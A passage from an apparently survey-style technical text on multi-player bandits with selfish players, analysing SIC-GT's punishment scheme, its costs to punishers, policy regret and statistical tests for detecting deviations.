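The formula sets the cap at 0.5625 × 0.467 = 0.2625. This gives p = 1 − √(0.2625/0.9) ≈ 0.460 for the best arm and 1 − √(0.2625/0.3) ≈ 0.065 for the second. The other two arms have means below the cap and need no punisher. The probabilities add up to only 0.525, but each punisher must choose an arm in every round, so SIC-GT divides each probability by their sum.

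| Mean of the arm | Deviator earns under uniform play | Probability from the formula | Deviator earns at most | Probability after rescaling | Deviator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.506 | 0.460 | 0.263 | 0.877 | 0.014 |
| 0.3 | 0.169 | 0.065 | 0.263 | 0.123 | 0.231 |
| 0.2 | 0.113 | 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0.200 |
| 0.1 | 0.056 | 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 |

After rescaling, the deviator does best on the second arm, where it earns 0.231, about half of the 0.467 it would earn by cooperating. The punishers earn even less. They could hold the deviator to at most about 0.153 on any of the four arms if each chose the three best arms with probabilities 0.588, 0.286 and 0.126. But the formula is simple to compute, and any cap well below 0.467 is enough to deter a selfish player with many rounds left.

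### Estimating the arms before punishing

The formula requires the means, which the punishers know only approximately. When the punishment begins, they cycle through all the arms until each punisher has estimated every mean to within a relative error of δ = (1 − γ)/(1 + 3γ), which is about 16% in the four-arm example. The deviator cannot obstruct these estimates by colliding with them, because under full sensing a player sees the quality of its arm even when it collides.

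Errors of this size can raise the cap by a factor of (1 + δ)/(1 − δ). Boursier and Perchet chose δ so that the new cap is α̃μ̄, with α̃ = (1 + γ)/2, which is halfway between γμ̄ and the cooperative reward μ̄. Their Lemma 21 states the resulting guarantee. If M − 1 players start the punishment in round T_p, then whatever the remaining player does,

expected reward up to T ≤ expected reward up to T_p + t_p, plus α̃ × μ̄ × (T − T_p − t_p),

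where t_p is the time the punishers spend on estimation. It is of order K × log T / ((1 − α̃)² × μ_(K)), with μ_(K) the mean of the worst arm. In the example, α̃ is about 0.78, so after the estimation period the deviator earns at most 0.365 per round and loses at least 0.102 compared with cooperation.

With a horizon of a million rounds, the estimation period can last 116,000 rounds, because the bound behind the lemma allows up to about 29,000 readings for the arm with mean 0.1 and the punishers cycle through four arms. During this period, the deviator can pick the best free arm and earn up to 0.6 per round, more than it would by cooperating. It might gain about 15,500 this way, and at a loss of 0.102 per round, cancelling that gain would take another 152,000 rounds. In this example, the lemma guarantees deterrence only if about 270,000 rounds remain after detection. With accurate estimates,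 the deviator loses 0.236 per round and about 180,000 rounds are enough.

The worst arm determines how long estimation takes. If its mean were 0.01 instead of 0.1, the punishers might still be estimating it when the million rounds ended.

### What SIC-GT guarantees

Theorem 6, Boursier and Perchet's main result on SIC-GT, covers both its regret and its robustness, for at least three players. Write μ_(k) for the k-th best mean. If everyone follows the algorithm, the expected collective regret is at most of order

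Σ_{k>M} log T / (μ_(M) − μ_(k)) + M × K² × log T + M² × K × log²( log T / (μ_(M) − μ_(M+1))² ).

The first term comes from exploration, the second from the initial count and the third from the messages. The third grows extremely slowly with T, because it contains the logarithm of a logarithm. Unlike in Selfish-Robust MMAB, the exploration term has no factor of M, because the players share their estimates. The survey by Boursier and Perchet concludes that a group with selfish players can still perform as well as it would under central control.

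This is true of the growth rate, but the constants are large. With the three radios, a million rounds, and estimates that match the true means, the leaders' margins would not separate the 0.7 channel from the 0.5 channel until phase 14, after each radio had tried both channels nearly 33,000 times. By then, the group would have lost about 36,000 transmissions to exploration alone. That is only 1.5% of the 2.4 million it could make, but a central controller could keep the loss near 48.

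The second part of the theorem states that SIC-GT is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε of order

Σ_{k>M} log T / (μ_(M) − μ_(k)) + K² × log T + M × K × log²( log T / (μ_(M) − μ_(M+1))² ) + K × log T / (α² × μ_(K)),

where α = (1 − γ)/2. The four terms correspond to the periods in which a cheat can gain something. It can profit during exploration, the initial count and the messages, and once more while the punishers estimate the arms. During exploration, for instance, it can skip the bad arms without colliding with anyone. But the honest players still use each good arm as often as the schedule requires, so only the leftover turns are available to the cheat.

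Apart from these gains, a deviator earns at most μ̄ per round before the punishment and at most α̃μ̄ per round once it starts. Its total is therefore highest if the punishment never starts. The bound is on total reward over the whole game, so it also covers a player who deviates near the end, when too few rounds remain to punish it. ε includes the possible gain from doing so.

SIC-GT is also (α, ε)-stable with the same α. Before the alarm, a deviator can cause another player at most one collision outside the initial count and the messages. After the alarm, once estimation is over, the deviator loses at least a fraction α of the cooperative reward in each round, while another player can lose all of it. For the three radios, α is 0.18, compared with 0.78 for Selfish-Robust MMAB. Ignoring the slack ε, an attacker willing to give up 100 transmissions might make another radio lose about 560 under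 SIC-GT and about 130 under Selfish-Robust MMAB.

### When players value arms differently

RSD-GT is Boursier and Perchet's algorithm for settings where an arm's mean reward differs between players. It aims for random serial dictatorship, in which players choose their arms one after another. The algorithm divides play into blocks. In the first block, player 1 chooses first, then player 2, and so on. In the next, player 2 chooses first and player 1 last. Since everyone comes first equally often, a cheat gains nothing by securing a particular rank. With M players, the rotation needs only M orders instead of all M!, or 10 instead of 3.6 million for ten players.

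Each player explores until it knows its M best arms and their order. It then waits for its own block and sends the list to the others by colliding with them. Every player repeats the list, so tampering is again detectable. Once everyone has sent a list, all players can work out who should be on which arm in every block.

A player might send a false list to push another player off a good arm, and then play a different arm from the one the list assigns it. To deter this, each player randomly inspects another with probability √(log T)/T in each round, by visiting the arm assigned to that player. If the two do not collide, the inspector triggers the punishment. Over a million rounds, a player can expect fewer than four inspections, but one that was never on its assigned arm would have about a 2% chance of going undetected.

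Punishment is harder than in SIC-GT because the punishers do not know what each arm is worth to the deviator. Suppose that, in the four-arm example, the arm with mean 0.2 for the others has mean 0.95 for one player and is its favourite. While everyone cooperates, that player gets the arm in every block, because the others prefer the two better ones. If it cheats, the punishers calculate their probabilities from their own means and leave the 0.2 arm free. The deviator still earns 0.95 per round, the same as when it cooperated.

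RSD-GT therefore assumes that the players' means are similar. Each arm has a common value μ_k, and every player's own mean for it lies between (1 − δ)μ_k and (1 + δ)μ_k. (This δ measures how much players differ and has nothing to do with the estimation error above.) A punisher can misjudge both the arm's value to the deviator and the deviator's average over its best arms, each by a factor of up to (1 + δ)/(1 − δ). The punishment works only if the cap remains below the cooperative reward despite both errors, which requires

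r = (1 − ((1 + δ)/(1 − δ))² × γ)/2 > 0,

or equivalently δ < (1 − √γ)/(1 + √γ).

For three players, the limit is 14% with four arms, 11% with five and under 3% with twenty. It becomes stricter with more arms because the punishers have more of them to cover. Even when there are as many players as arms, the limit stays below 25%.

If the condition holds, RSD-GT is an ε-Nash equilibrium with ε of order log T. Its RSD-regret is of order MK × log T/Δ² + MK² × log T, where Δ is the smallest difference between neighbouring arms in any player's ranking of its best arms. Boursier and Perchet doubt that punishment is possible when means differ arbitrarily, and they leave open whether another robust algorithm exists for that case.

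### The harshest punishment in other games

A formula like SIC-GT's is rarely available outside the bandit problem. The general theory starts from a player's minmax value, the lowest average reward the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can. According to the folk theorem, players who meet repeatedly and care enough about the future can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each of them more than its minmax value. In the proof, the other players punish a deviator by holding it to that value forever, which requires them to know how to do so.

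*The Myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2007) proves that computing the minmax value with three players is NP-hard, so no known method can do it in reasonable time for every game. The problem remains NP-hard even if all payoffs are 0 or 1 and an approximation is good enough. With two players the problem is easy, because a single punisher and its target play a zero-sum game, which can be solved efficiently.

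The proof uses the problem of colouring a graph's nodes with three colours so that no two linked nodes share a colour. Two punishers each name a node and a colour. The third player picks one punisher and guesses which node that punisher named. It wins if the guess is right, or if the punishers contradict each other by giving one node two colours or two linked nodes the same colour. If the graph has n nodes and a valid colouring exists, the punishers can follow it and choose their nodes at random, so that the third player wins with probability 1/n. If no valid colouring exists, the punishers sometimes contradict each other, and the third player can win with probability at least 1/n + 1/(3n²). Calculating the harshest punishment accurately enough would therefore settle whether the graph can be coloured, which is a famously hard problem.

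Choosing a milder punishment probably wouldn't let players avoid the difficulty. Borgs and colleagues also proved that finding any equilibrium of an infinitely repeated game with three or more players, even an approximate one, is as hard as finding one for a single-round game with one player fewer, which researchers believe is intractable too.

The multi-player bandit is an anonymous game, a class that Borgs and colleagues identified as an exception. In an anonymous game, a player's reward depends on how many others choose each action, not on who they are. For a fixed number of actions, the minmax value can be approximated as closely as desired in time polynomial in the number of players. SIC-GT does not need the minmax value, because any cap sufficiently below μ̄ is enough.

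Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, accept the hardness proof but dispute its practical meaning. In the model of Borgs and colleagues, punishers have to randomise independently. If they can coordinate their random choices, they can find the harshest punishment quickly by linear programming. They need a shared secret to keep the deviator from predicting those choices. Halpern and colleagues assume that players have limited computing power and can remember earlier rounds. After a deviation, the other players use their moves to exchange a random number protected by public-key encryption, then derive the same sequence of seemingly random choices from it. The deviator sees every move but cannot break the encryption in the time it has. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the players can find an ε-Nash equilibrium of this kind in polynomial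 time.

Coordination would also make the punishment harsher in the four-arm example. If two punishers knew that the third player was the cheat, one could stay on the 0.9 arm while the other chose the 0.3 arm 60% of the time and the 0.2 arm 40% of the time. The cheat would earn at most 0.12 per round, instead of 0.231 under SIC-GT. With a shared secret, the punishers could avoid ever choosing the same arm and lower this to 0.106, the least that any two punishers can achieve. But Halpern and colleagues assume that everyone sees who played what. The players in SIC-GT see only their own collisions, so they do not know whom to leave out when they divide up the arms or share a secret.

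## Counting what the punishers lose

Suppose that the punishment starts in round t₀ and that each punisher then earns c less per round than it did under cooperation. By the end of the game, each of them has lost

c × (T − t₀).

For any fixed t₀, this loss grows in proportion to T. It also does so if the punishment starts after a fixed fraction of the game; if it starts halfway, each punisher loses cT/2. The loss is sublinear only if the punishment starts so late that the remaining rounds are a vanishing share of the game. If it starts √T rounds before the end, each punisher loses c√T, so in a game of a million rounds it loses c in each of the last thousand.

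An attacker has no reason to wait that long. SIC-GT starts exploring after on the order of log T rounds, and from then on a single deliberate collision triggers the punishment. Nearly all the rounds remain at that point, so the punishers incur linear regret under such an attack, as *Multi-Player Bandits Robust to Adversarial Collisions* (2022) shows.

The formula gives a linear loss only if c does not shrink as the game gets longer. In SIC-GT it does not, because once the punishers have estimated the arms, they choose among them with the same probabilities in every round. Let p_k be the probability that a punisher chooses arm k. It earns the arm's mean μ_k only if the deviator and the other M − 2 punishers are all elsewhere. If the deviator is on arm d, a punisher therefore expects

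Σ_{k≠d} μ_k × p_k × (1 − p_k)^(M−2)

per round, and the horizon does not appear in this sum.

### Where SIC-GT's guarantees stop

SIC-GT's regret bound of order log T does not include this loss, because Boursier and Perchet derive the bound from separate lemmas on exploration and messages, both of which assume that all players follow SIC-GT. Even among honest players, the initial count can fail or an estimate can be far off, with probability of order KM log T/T. The group can lose at most MT, so these failures add only about KM² log T to the expected regret, whereas the loss after a deliberate deviation is not multiplied by such a small probability.

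The rest of the theorem is about the deviator. The ε-Nash property limits the deviator's gain but not the others' losses. The stability property limits each of the others' losses only relative to the deviator's, to at most 1/α times as much, ignoring the slack ε.

In the four-arm example, α is about 0.22. If the deviator loses 236,000 over a million rounds, then under the property another player can lose up to 1.08 million. That is more than twice the 467,000 this player could have earned, so the property does not limit the punishers' losses. Boursier and Perchet themselves describe the punishment as a considerable loss for every player until the game ends.

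### The four-arm example continued

With arms of 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, each of the three players earns 0.467 per round by cooperating. After a deviation, each of the two punishers chooses the 0.9 arm with probability 0.877 and the 0.3 arm with probability 0.123. The deviator does best on the 0.3 arm, where it earns 0.231.

With the deviator there, a punisher earns something only if it is on the 0.9 arm and the other punisher is not. Its expected reward is

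0.9 × 0.877 × 0.123 ≈ 0.097.

Each punisher loses 0.369 per round, while the deviator loses 0.236. Over a million rounds of punishment, the two punishers together lose about 739,000 and the deviator 236,000. The group loses 975,000 of the 1.4 million it could have earned.

Most of the punishers' loss comes from colliding with each other, which they do in 78% of rounds. They have to choose independently, and both spend most of their time guarding the same arm.

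The joint loss of 739,000 is calculated as if the punishers knew the means from the start. While they are estimating the means, they cycle through all four arms without choosing the same arm at once, and each earns 0.375 per round if the deviator also avoids the arms they are using. If this lasts for 116,000 of the million rounds, as the bound on the estimation period allows, their joint loss falls to about 675,000.

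A deviator that stays on the 0.9 arm earns only about 0.014 per round. The punishers do even worse than before, because only the 0.3 arm can now reward them, and each earns 0.3 × 0.123 × 0.877 ≈ 0.032. If the deviator moves to one of the two unguarded arms, each punisher earns 0.130. So c lies between 0.337 and 0.434, whichever arm the deviator chooses. If the punishers had instead yielded the best arm and taken turns on the 0.3 and 0.2 arms, each would have earned 0.25 and the deviator 0.9.

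Punishers can lose less than their target. For the three radios, the same formula gives probabilities of 0.416, 0.339 and 0.245 for the three best channels and leaves the others unguarded. The deviator does best on the 0.5 channel and earns 0.5 per round, while each punisher earns 0.527. All three would have earned 0.8 by cooperating. Because the good channels are similar, the punishers spread out more and collide with each other in 35% of rounds. Even so, the three radios together lose about 845,000 transmissions in a million rounds.

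### Three benchmarks for the loss

So far, c has measured a punisher's loss against full cooperation. But full cooperation may no longer be available once somebody has deviated, so the loss could also reasonably be measured against what the punisher would have earned by yielding. External regret uses a third comparison, with what the punisher would have earned by playing a single action throughout while everyone else played as they did.

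The table shows how much each punisher loses per round once the punishment has started. The last column is for the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, in which each player gets 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection.

| Compared with | Four arms, deviator on the 0.3 arm | Four arms, deviator on the 0.9 arm | Prisoner's dilemma, both defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | 0.369 | 0.434 | 1 |
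| Yielding | 0.153 | 0.218 | −1 |
| Best single action, others' play unchanged | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0 |

Every positive number in the table indicates a linear loss. The punishers' loss is linear against all three benchmarks in the bandit, but only against full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who yields keeps cooperating with a player who always defects, and earns a payoff of 0. Punishing earns 1, so the punisher is better off. But in the bandit, a player who yields still has decent arms to use.

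The last row differs for a related reason. In the prisoner's dilemma, defection is the best reply to defection, so neither player could do better by acting differently on their own, unlike SIC-GT's punishers. When the deviator is on the 0.3 arm, the 0.2 arm is always free, and a punisher who moved there would earn 0.2 instead of 0.097. When the deviator is on the 0.9 arm, a punisher who stayed on the 0.3 arm would earn 0.263 instead of 0.032.

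External regret over the whole game can hide this loss because it is negative during cooperation. A player who stayed on the 0.9 arm while the others kept to their rotation would be alone there in one round out of three, and would earn 0.3 per round instead of 0.467. Later losses must offset this negative regret before the total becomes positive. Suppose the punishment starts halfway through a million rounds and the deviator then uses the 0.3 arm. Each punisher loses 185,000 compared with cooperation, yet it would have earned 77,000 less by playing the best single arm throughout. A punisher's external regret over the game is positive only if the punishment starts within about the first fifth.

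Collective regret, the measure in SIC-GT's theorem, has the opposite fault. As with the radios, it does not rise when one player takes the best arm and the others yield, even though each of the others loses 0.217 per round. A designer who looked only at collective regret would therefore never punish a player for taking the best arm.

### Policy regret

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that external regret compares the player with an impossible situation, in which the opponent responds to the player's real actions while the player collects the rewards of other actions. An algorithm could lower its external regret by provoking the opponent into making every action equally bad, since no alternative would then look better.

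Their replacement is policy regret. Let u_t(a_1, …, a_t) be the player's reward in round t, which may depend on everything it has done so far. Then

P_T = max_a Σ u_t(a, …, a) − Σ u_t(a_1, …, a_t),

where both sums run over all T rounds. The first sum is what the player would have earned by playing the same action from the beginning, including the effect on the opponent.

In the prisoner's dilemma against grim trigger, external regret and policy regret rank constant cooperation and constant defection in opposite orders. Over a million rounds, a player who always cooperates has an external regret of a million and no policy regret. A player who always defects has no external regret but a policy regret of 999,998, because it earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, instead of 2 in every round.

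Policy regret is a more sensible way to judge a player who faces a threat, but Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. Their proof uses an opponent that looks only at the player's first action. If that action was y, the player suffers the maximum loss in every later round, and otherwise it loses nothing. Any algorithm chooses some action with positive probability p in the first round, and if the opponent picks this action as y, the algorithm loses about pT on average over T rounds. Its external regret is zero, because after the first round all actions have the same loss.

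Grim trigger is much the same kind of opponent. A learner that does not know the rule may discover it by breaking it, and by then it is too late to return to cooperation.

If the opponent remembers only the last m rounds, the learner can recover. Arora and colleagues have it play each action for a block of rounds and learn from the block's average reward. Only the first m rounds of a block depend on what the learner did before the block, so their effect on the average is small if the block is long. For an ordinary bandit, this gives policy regret of order T^(2/3) over T rounds, or 10,000 over a million rounds, ignoring constants.

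*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) improves the rate to √T, up to logarithmic factors, in games where the players see only part of the state, and proves a matching lower bound. The opponent must follow a fixed rule that depends on a limited number of recent policies and responds smoothly to changes in them. The learner changes its policy only rarely, so the opponent's adjustments add little to its regret. A group that switches to permanent punishment once misbehaviour passes a threshold violates both the memory and smoothness conditions.

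An algorithm with low policy regret can still have high external regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) gives an example in which no algorithm can keep both policy regret and external regret sublinear. In a simple version, a player chooses 1 or 0 in each round. After two 1s in a row, choosing 1 again earns ½ and choosing 0 earns 1. In all other cases the player earns nothing.

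Choosing 0 after a run of 1s earns an extra ½ immediately, but the next two rounds pay nothing, so the player does best by always choosing 1. A player who does this has no policy regret but has external regret of ½ per round, because choosing 0 would have earned 1 each time if the past were unchanged. A player who always chooses 0 has no external regret but earns nothing. As in the prisoner's dilemma, choosing the action that looks better in each round removes the conditions that made it look better.

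The same authors proved that both kinds of regret stay low if both players use stable no-regret algorithms. An algorithm is stable if changing the opponent's last few actions barely affects what it does next, on average over the game. Common methods such as Exp3 and multiplicative weights are stable, but grim trigger is not, because one defection changes everything it does afterwards. The theorem therefore removes the conflict between the two measures only for players who don't threaten lasting punishment.

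Low external regret is not a reliable sign that players have stopped cooperating, either. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) studies two sellers competing for a customer who buys from the cheaper one, and shows that algorithms without external regret can sustain arbitrarily high prices. For example, suppose both sellers always post the same price, split the sales, and vary the price together between 1/e and 1, so that it exceeds any q in this range with probability 1/(eq). The average price is 2/e ≈ 0.74, so each seller earns an average of 1/e ≈ 0.37. A seller who instead posted a fixed price q would get every customer whenever the common price was higher, and would earn the same average, q × 1/(eq) = 1/e. Neither seller therefore has any external regret, although both charge far more than they would under competition.

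*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) finds that high prices do not require threats. If one seller commits to any no-regret algorithm and the other does reasonably well against it, both earn a constant fraction of what a monopolist would make. The second seller can do this with a fixed distribution of prices, which cannot contain a threat because it never responds to the first seller.

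### Repeated Policy Regret

Policy regret compares a player only with constant actions. A member of a cooperating group follows a more complicated rule, and so do the players around it. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, therefore define Repeated Policy Regret in terms of strategies. A strategy specifies what a player does after every possible history. In terms of rewards, the regret is

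R_T = (the most the player could have expected from another sequence of strategies) − (what it expected from its own),

with the other players' strategies unchanged. Their actions may still change, because a different move by the player leads to a different history.

The main example is tit-for-tat, a rule for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Each player earns 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 1.0 and the other earns 0. Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate, so each has an external regret of 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4 per round, or 400,000 over a million rounds. If both players keep their external regret sublinear, they end up defecting in almost all rounds and earn about 0.2 per round.

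Two players who follow tit-for-tat have a Repeated Policy Regret of at most 0.4 over the entire game. A player who defects gains 0.4, but its opponent copies the defection in the next round. The player earns 0 in that round if it returns to cooperation, or 0.2 per round if it keeps defecting, instead of 0.6. Only a defection in the last round goes unanswered. The same calculation applies to two players who follow grim trigger, so by this measure cooperating is not a mistake for either pair.

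Liu and colleagues also prove that low Repeated Policy Regret is impossible, even in very simple games, unless the strategies the player is compared with are restricted. In one such game, the opponent chooses a side of a coin and the player guesses it. The opponent always chooses the side the player is less likely to guess, so the player is wrong at least half the time. Some strategy that may change freely from round to round would have guessed right every time, so the player's regret against it is at least T/2 over T rounds. The comparison strategies must therefore change only a little in total over the game.

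Limiting how much they change is not enough if they have perfect memory. The length of the history gives the round number, so a single fixed rule can prescribe the right guess for each round. The regret is again at least T/2.

The opponent must also not have perfect memory, and the proof of this uses an opponent that resembles a grim trigger. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which the opponent has two additional moves for the first round. After one of them, it copies the player's first action in the second round, and after the other, it does the opposite. From then on, it repeats its own last action forever. The opponent knows the player's strategy and picks its first move so that it will end up defecting with probability at least one half. The right first action would have given the player permanent cooperation, but the player had no way of knowing which action that was. It loses at least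 0.5 per round compared with a player who happened to choose correctly, on a scale where mutual cooperation is worth 3 and mutual defection 1. The opponent needs to remember only the previous round, because its own last action records the outcome.

To rule out such cases, Liu and colleagues require that older rounds have less influence than recent ones on a player's choices. If two histories share their last L rounds, the ratio of a player's probabilities of choosing any given action after them must lie between 1 − γ^(L+1) and its inverse, for some γ below 1. As L grows, both bounds approach 1.

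This condition excludes the strategies that make the measure attractive. Tit-for-tat fails it for every γ below 1, because it cooperates with probability 1 after some histories and 0 after others. A version of tit-for-tat that makes occasional mistakes can meet the condition with a γ close to 1. Grim trigger fails even with mistakes, because a defection a thousand rounds ago affects it as much as one in the last round.

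Liu and colleagues have an efficient method for a simplified regret that considers changes in one round at a time. For two players, its guarantee requires γ to be at most 1/8, so an opponent who cooperates with probability 0.8 after one history must cooperate with probability at least 0.7 after every other. Such a mild response could hardly deter anyone from defecting. In experiments, the method helped players settle on the better of two equilibria in the stag hunt, where hunting together pays each player 1.0 and playing safe pays 0.5. But hunting together is already an equilibrium of a single round of that game, so players need no threat to sustain it.

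A player minimizing Repeated Policy Regret has reason to obey a threat, but not always to carry one out. In the four-arm example, suppose one punisher leaves for the 0.2 arm. The other keeps punishing, because SIC-GT's punishment doesn't respond to anything once it has begun. The deviator still prefers the 0.3 arm, where it now earns 0.263. The punisher that left earns 0.2 instead of 0.097. A punisher that stays therefore loses 0.103 per round, so its Repeated Policy Regret is linear too.

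In the prisoner's dilemma, whether punishment causes regret depends on the deviator's strategy. Against a player who will always defect, grim trigger's permanent defection is the best reply and causes no regret. Suppose instead that the other player follows tit-for-tat and defects once by mistake. If the grim-trigger player did not punish the mistake, the other player would return to cooperation and both would earn 0.6 per round. With grim trigger, both soon earn 0.2. The punisher then loses 0.4 in every remaining round, so its total loss grows linearly with the number of rounds, which external regret would not measure.

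### Weighing the threat against its cost

Punishers lose nothing by a threat they never carry out, and they can gain a lot from it. In the four-arm example, if two players both insist on the 0.9 arm, they earn nothing while the third can earn 0.3, so the group loses 1.1 of its 1.4 per round. If only one player insists and the others yield, the others each earn 0.25 per round instead of 0.467. A threat that prevents this gives each honest player another 217,000 over a million rounds. The threat works because the deviator would lose reward if it were carried out.

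For an honest player, even a fairly unreliable threat can be better than none. Suppose that without a threat, one player would certainly take the best arm and the others would yield. With the threat, an honest player earns 0.467 per round if everyone cooperates and 0.097 if the group has to punish from the beginning. The threat therefore raises an honest player's average earnings as long as the group has to carry it out in fewer than 59% of games. If the deviator stays on the 0.9 arm despite the punishment, that threshold drops to 50%.

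The comparison changes if the group can remove the incentive to cheat without a threat, as it can with Selfish-Robust MMAB, the rotation that ignores collisions. For the three radios, sharing statistics could save at most 96 transmissions in a million rounds, leaving aside the start-up phase. The rotating group loses at most two transmissions to a single deliberate collision, but under SIC-GT the same collision starts a punishment in which 845,000 can be lost. The saving is worth that risk only if fewer than about one game in 9,000 has such a collision early on.

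Some evidence suggests that the cost of punishment may be temporary. *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* reports an experiment in which members of some human groups could pay to reduce another member's earnings. In the early rounds, these groups earned less than groups that could only express disapproval. They also appeared to earn less than groups with no sanctions, although that difference was not statistically clear (p = 0.062). Their earnings then rose as members contributed more, while earnings showed no such rise in groups with no sanctions or with private disapproval.

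Those participants could choose whom to punish and could stop when the person's behaviour improved. Their early losses led to better cooperation later. Under grim trigger, cooperation never resumes, and the punishers lose c per round until the end.

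## Keeping the punishment from being triggered needlessly

A threat of punishment saves reward only if the player who might trigger it is selfish, knows the rule and decides not to cheat. The group loses at least as much reward from the punishment when honest players trigger it by mistake, when bad luck looks like cheating, when an attacker triggers it on purpose, or when a newcomer breaks an unfamiliar rule.

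### What a false alarm costs

Suppose the three radios are all honest and one mistakenly raises the alarm under SIC-GT. All three then start punishing. If one had really deviated, only the other two would punish, and the deviator would look for a channel they leave free. After a false alarm, all three choose among the same three channels, with probabilities 0.416, 0.339 and 0.245. Each earns 0.344 per round instead of 0.8. The group loses 1.37 per round, compared with 0.845 when a radio has actually deviated.

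If a false alarm occurs early in the game with probability p, the expected loss is about p × 1.37 × T, which is linear regret for a fixed p. To keep the loss on the order of log T, the group must make p shrink roughly in proportion to (log T)/T. The last column of the table shows how rare false alarms must be to keep the expected loss from them within 3.5 × log T, which even a central controller would lose.

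| Rounds (T) | Expected loss if p is 1% | Highest affordable p |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 13,700 | 1 in 28,000 |
| 1 billion | 13.7 million | 1 in 19 million |
| 1 trillion | 13.7 billion | 1 in 14 billion |

When p is 1%, the group loses less than 0.6% of its reward, but over a million rounds that loss is already 280 times the controller's.

SIC-GT can use its threat of punishment because the probability of a mistake falls exponentially with the time players spend avoiding it. In Musical Chairs, for example, at least one of the K arms is always free for a player that has not yet settled, so the player finds a free arm with probability at least 1/K in each round. The probability that it is still searching after K × log T rounds is at most (1 − 1/K)^(K log T), which is below 1/T. For five channels and a million rounds, 69 rounds of searching reduce this probability to about one in five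 million, and another 69 would square it. SIC-GT sets the lengths of its other steps in the same way. The total probability of a mistake is of order (log T)/T, which is just small enough to keep the expected regret from mistaken punishment at order log T.

This works only if the players observe collisions perfectly. SIC-GT treats any unscheduled collision as a deviation, so a single false report triggers the punishment. If each radio's sensor wrongly reports a collision once in a million rounds on average, the three radios have a 95% chance of at least one false alarm over a million rounds. The expected loss is about 935,000 transmissions, or 39% of what they could have earned. To keep the expected loss near 48 transmissions, the three sensors together could average only one such error in about 14 billion rounds.

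### Testing players who randomise

SIC-GT's schedule fixes each player's moves, so one wrong move proves a deviation. Players who have agreed to randomise can't identify a deviation from a single move. Capitaine and colleagues study this problem in infinitely repeated games where everyone sees the others' actions but not the probabilities behind them. They compare it to anti-doping programmes, which track an athlete's blood values over time and impose sanctions once natural variation is no longer a plausible explanation. Their strategy, test-then-punish, applies the same idea to a grim trigger. The players cooperate until a statistical test rejects the hypothesis that everyone is following the agreement, and then they punish forever.

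Suppose two players have each agreed to choose A or B with equal probability, but one of them prefers A. In the version that Capitaine and colleagues call anytime testing, the other player keeps a score that starts at 1. After every round it multiplies the score by

(estimated probability of the action just chosen) / (agreed probability of that action).

The estimate for an action is the number of times the player has chosen it in earlier rounds plus 1, divided by the number of earlier rounds plus the number of possible actions. With two actions, A and B, each estimate is 1/2 in the first round, so the score stays at 1. If the player chooses A, the estimates for the second round are 2/3 for A and 1/3 for B. Choosing A again would multiply the score by 4/3, and choosing B would multiply it by 2/3. An honest player is equally likely to choose either, so its score does not grow on average.

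By Ville's inequality, a non-negative score that starts at 1 and does not grow on average has at most a 1 in x chance of ever reaching x. If N players each face such a test with a threshold of N/γ, the probability of a false alarm is therefore at most γ, even over infinitely many rounds. For two players and γ = 1%, the threshold is 200. A player who always chooses A reaches it after 12 rounds, one who chooses A 70% of the time needs about 90, and one who chooses A 55% of the time needs about 1,800.

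When detection is slow, the threat works only on more patient players. In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, grim trigger worked for a discount factor δ of 0.5 when players saw cheating immediately. If detection takes 90 rounds on average, the theorem requires a δ of about 0.993. Deviations too small for the test to detect quickly can still benefit a player slightly, so the result is an approximate equilibrium.

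With discounting, a false-alarm rate γ of 1% reduces each player's cooperative payoff by at most 1%, which Capitaine and colleagues accept as part of the approximation. A group of learners that counts all rounds equally would suffer the linear loss in the table. It could avoid this loss by letting γ shrink with the horizon, which would delay detection only briefly. Lowering γ to one in a million raises the threshold from 200 to 2 million, but a player who chooses A 70% of the time reaches the higher threshold after about 210 rounds, compared with 90 for the lower one.

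The anytime test's weakness is its long memory. Its guarantee covers only stationary deviations, in which the deviator uses the same wrong probabilities from the first round. A player can instead build up a good record and then exploit it. After 10,000 honest rounds split evenly between A and B, it could choose A about 450 times in a row before its score reached 200.

### Forgetting the past

The second version, batch testing, discards the old record. The players divide the game into batches of L rounds. At the end of each batch, they compare how often each player chose each action with the agreed probabilities, and they punish forever if the differences add up to more than a tolerance d. For N players with K actions each, the probability of a false alarm in one batch is at most

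2KN × exp(−2Ld²/K²).

This version covers every kind of deviation. A deviator that stays within the tolerance gains at most about d per round, apart from a small advantage from playing its most profitable actions early in each batch. If it exceeds the tolerance, the other players notice at the end of the batch. Unlike the anytime test, this version also gives the players approximately the right incentives after most possible histories.

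Capitaine and colleagues prove that, unless the tolerance is very large, a false alarm is certain to happen eventually if the players actually randomise, because each batch has a small but fixed chance of looking suspicious and there are infinitely many batches. They argue that the false alarm does little damage because it usually happens so late that discounting makes the loss negligible. They acknowledge that players who care about fairness or dislike risk may prefer the anytime test.

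The guarantee holds only if the players are extremely patient. For two players with two actions and an accuracy of ε = 0.1, each batch lasts about 1.1 million rounds, and the players must value a reward one batch later at more than 99% of the same reward today.

If the group knows the horizon T and counts all rounds equally, it can keep the number of batches finite and make false alarms rare enough. Setting L to about K² × log T/d² reduces their total probability to below the order of 1/T. A deviator can then gain up to d per round without detection, plus the reward of one batch before the punishment begins, or

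d × T + K² × log T/d²

in total. With two actions and a million rounds, this is smallest when d is about 0.048 and each batch lasts about 24,000 rounds. The possible gain is then about 72,000. It grows roughly like T^(2/3), much faster than the log T that SIC-GT achieves with perfect observation, but the gain per round still tends to zero.

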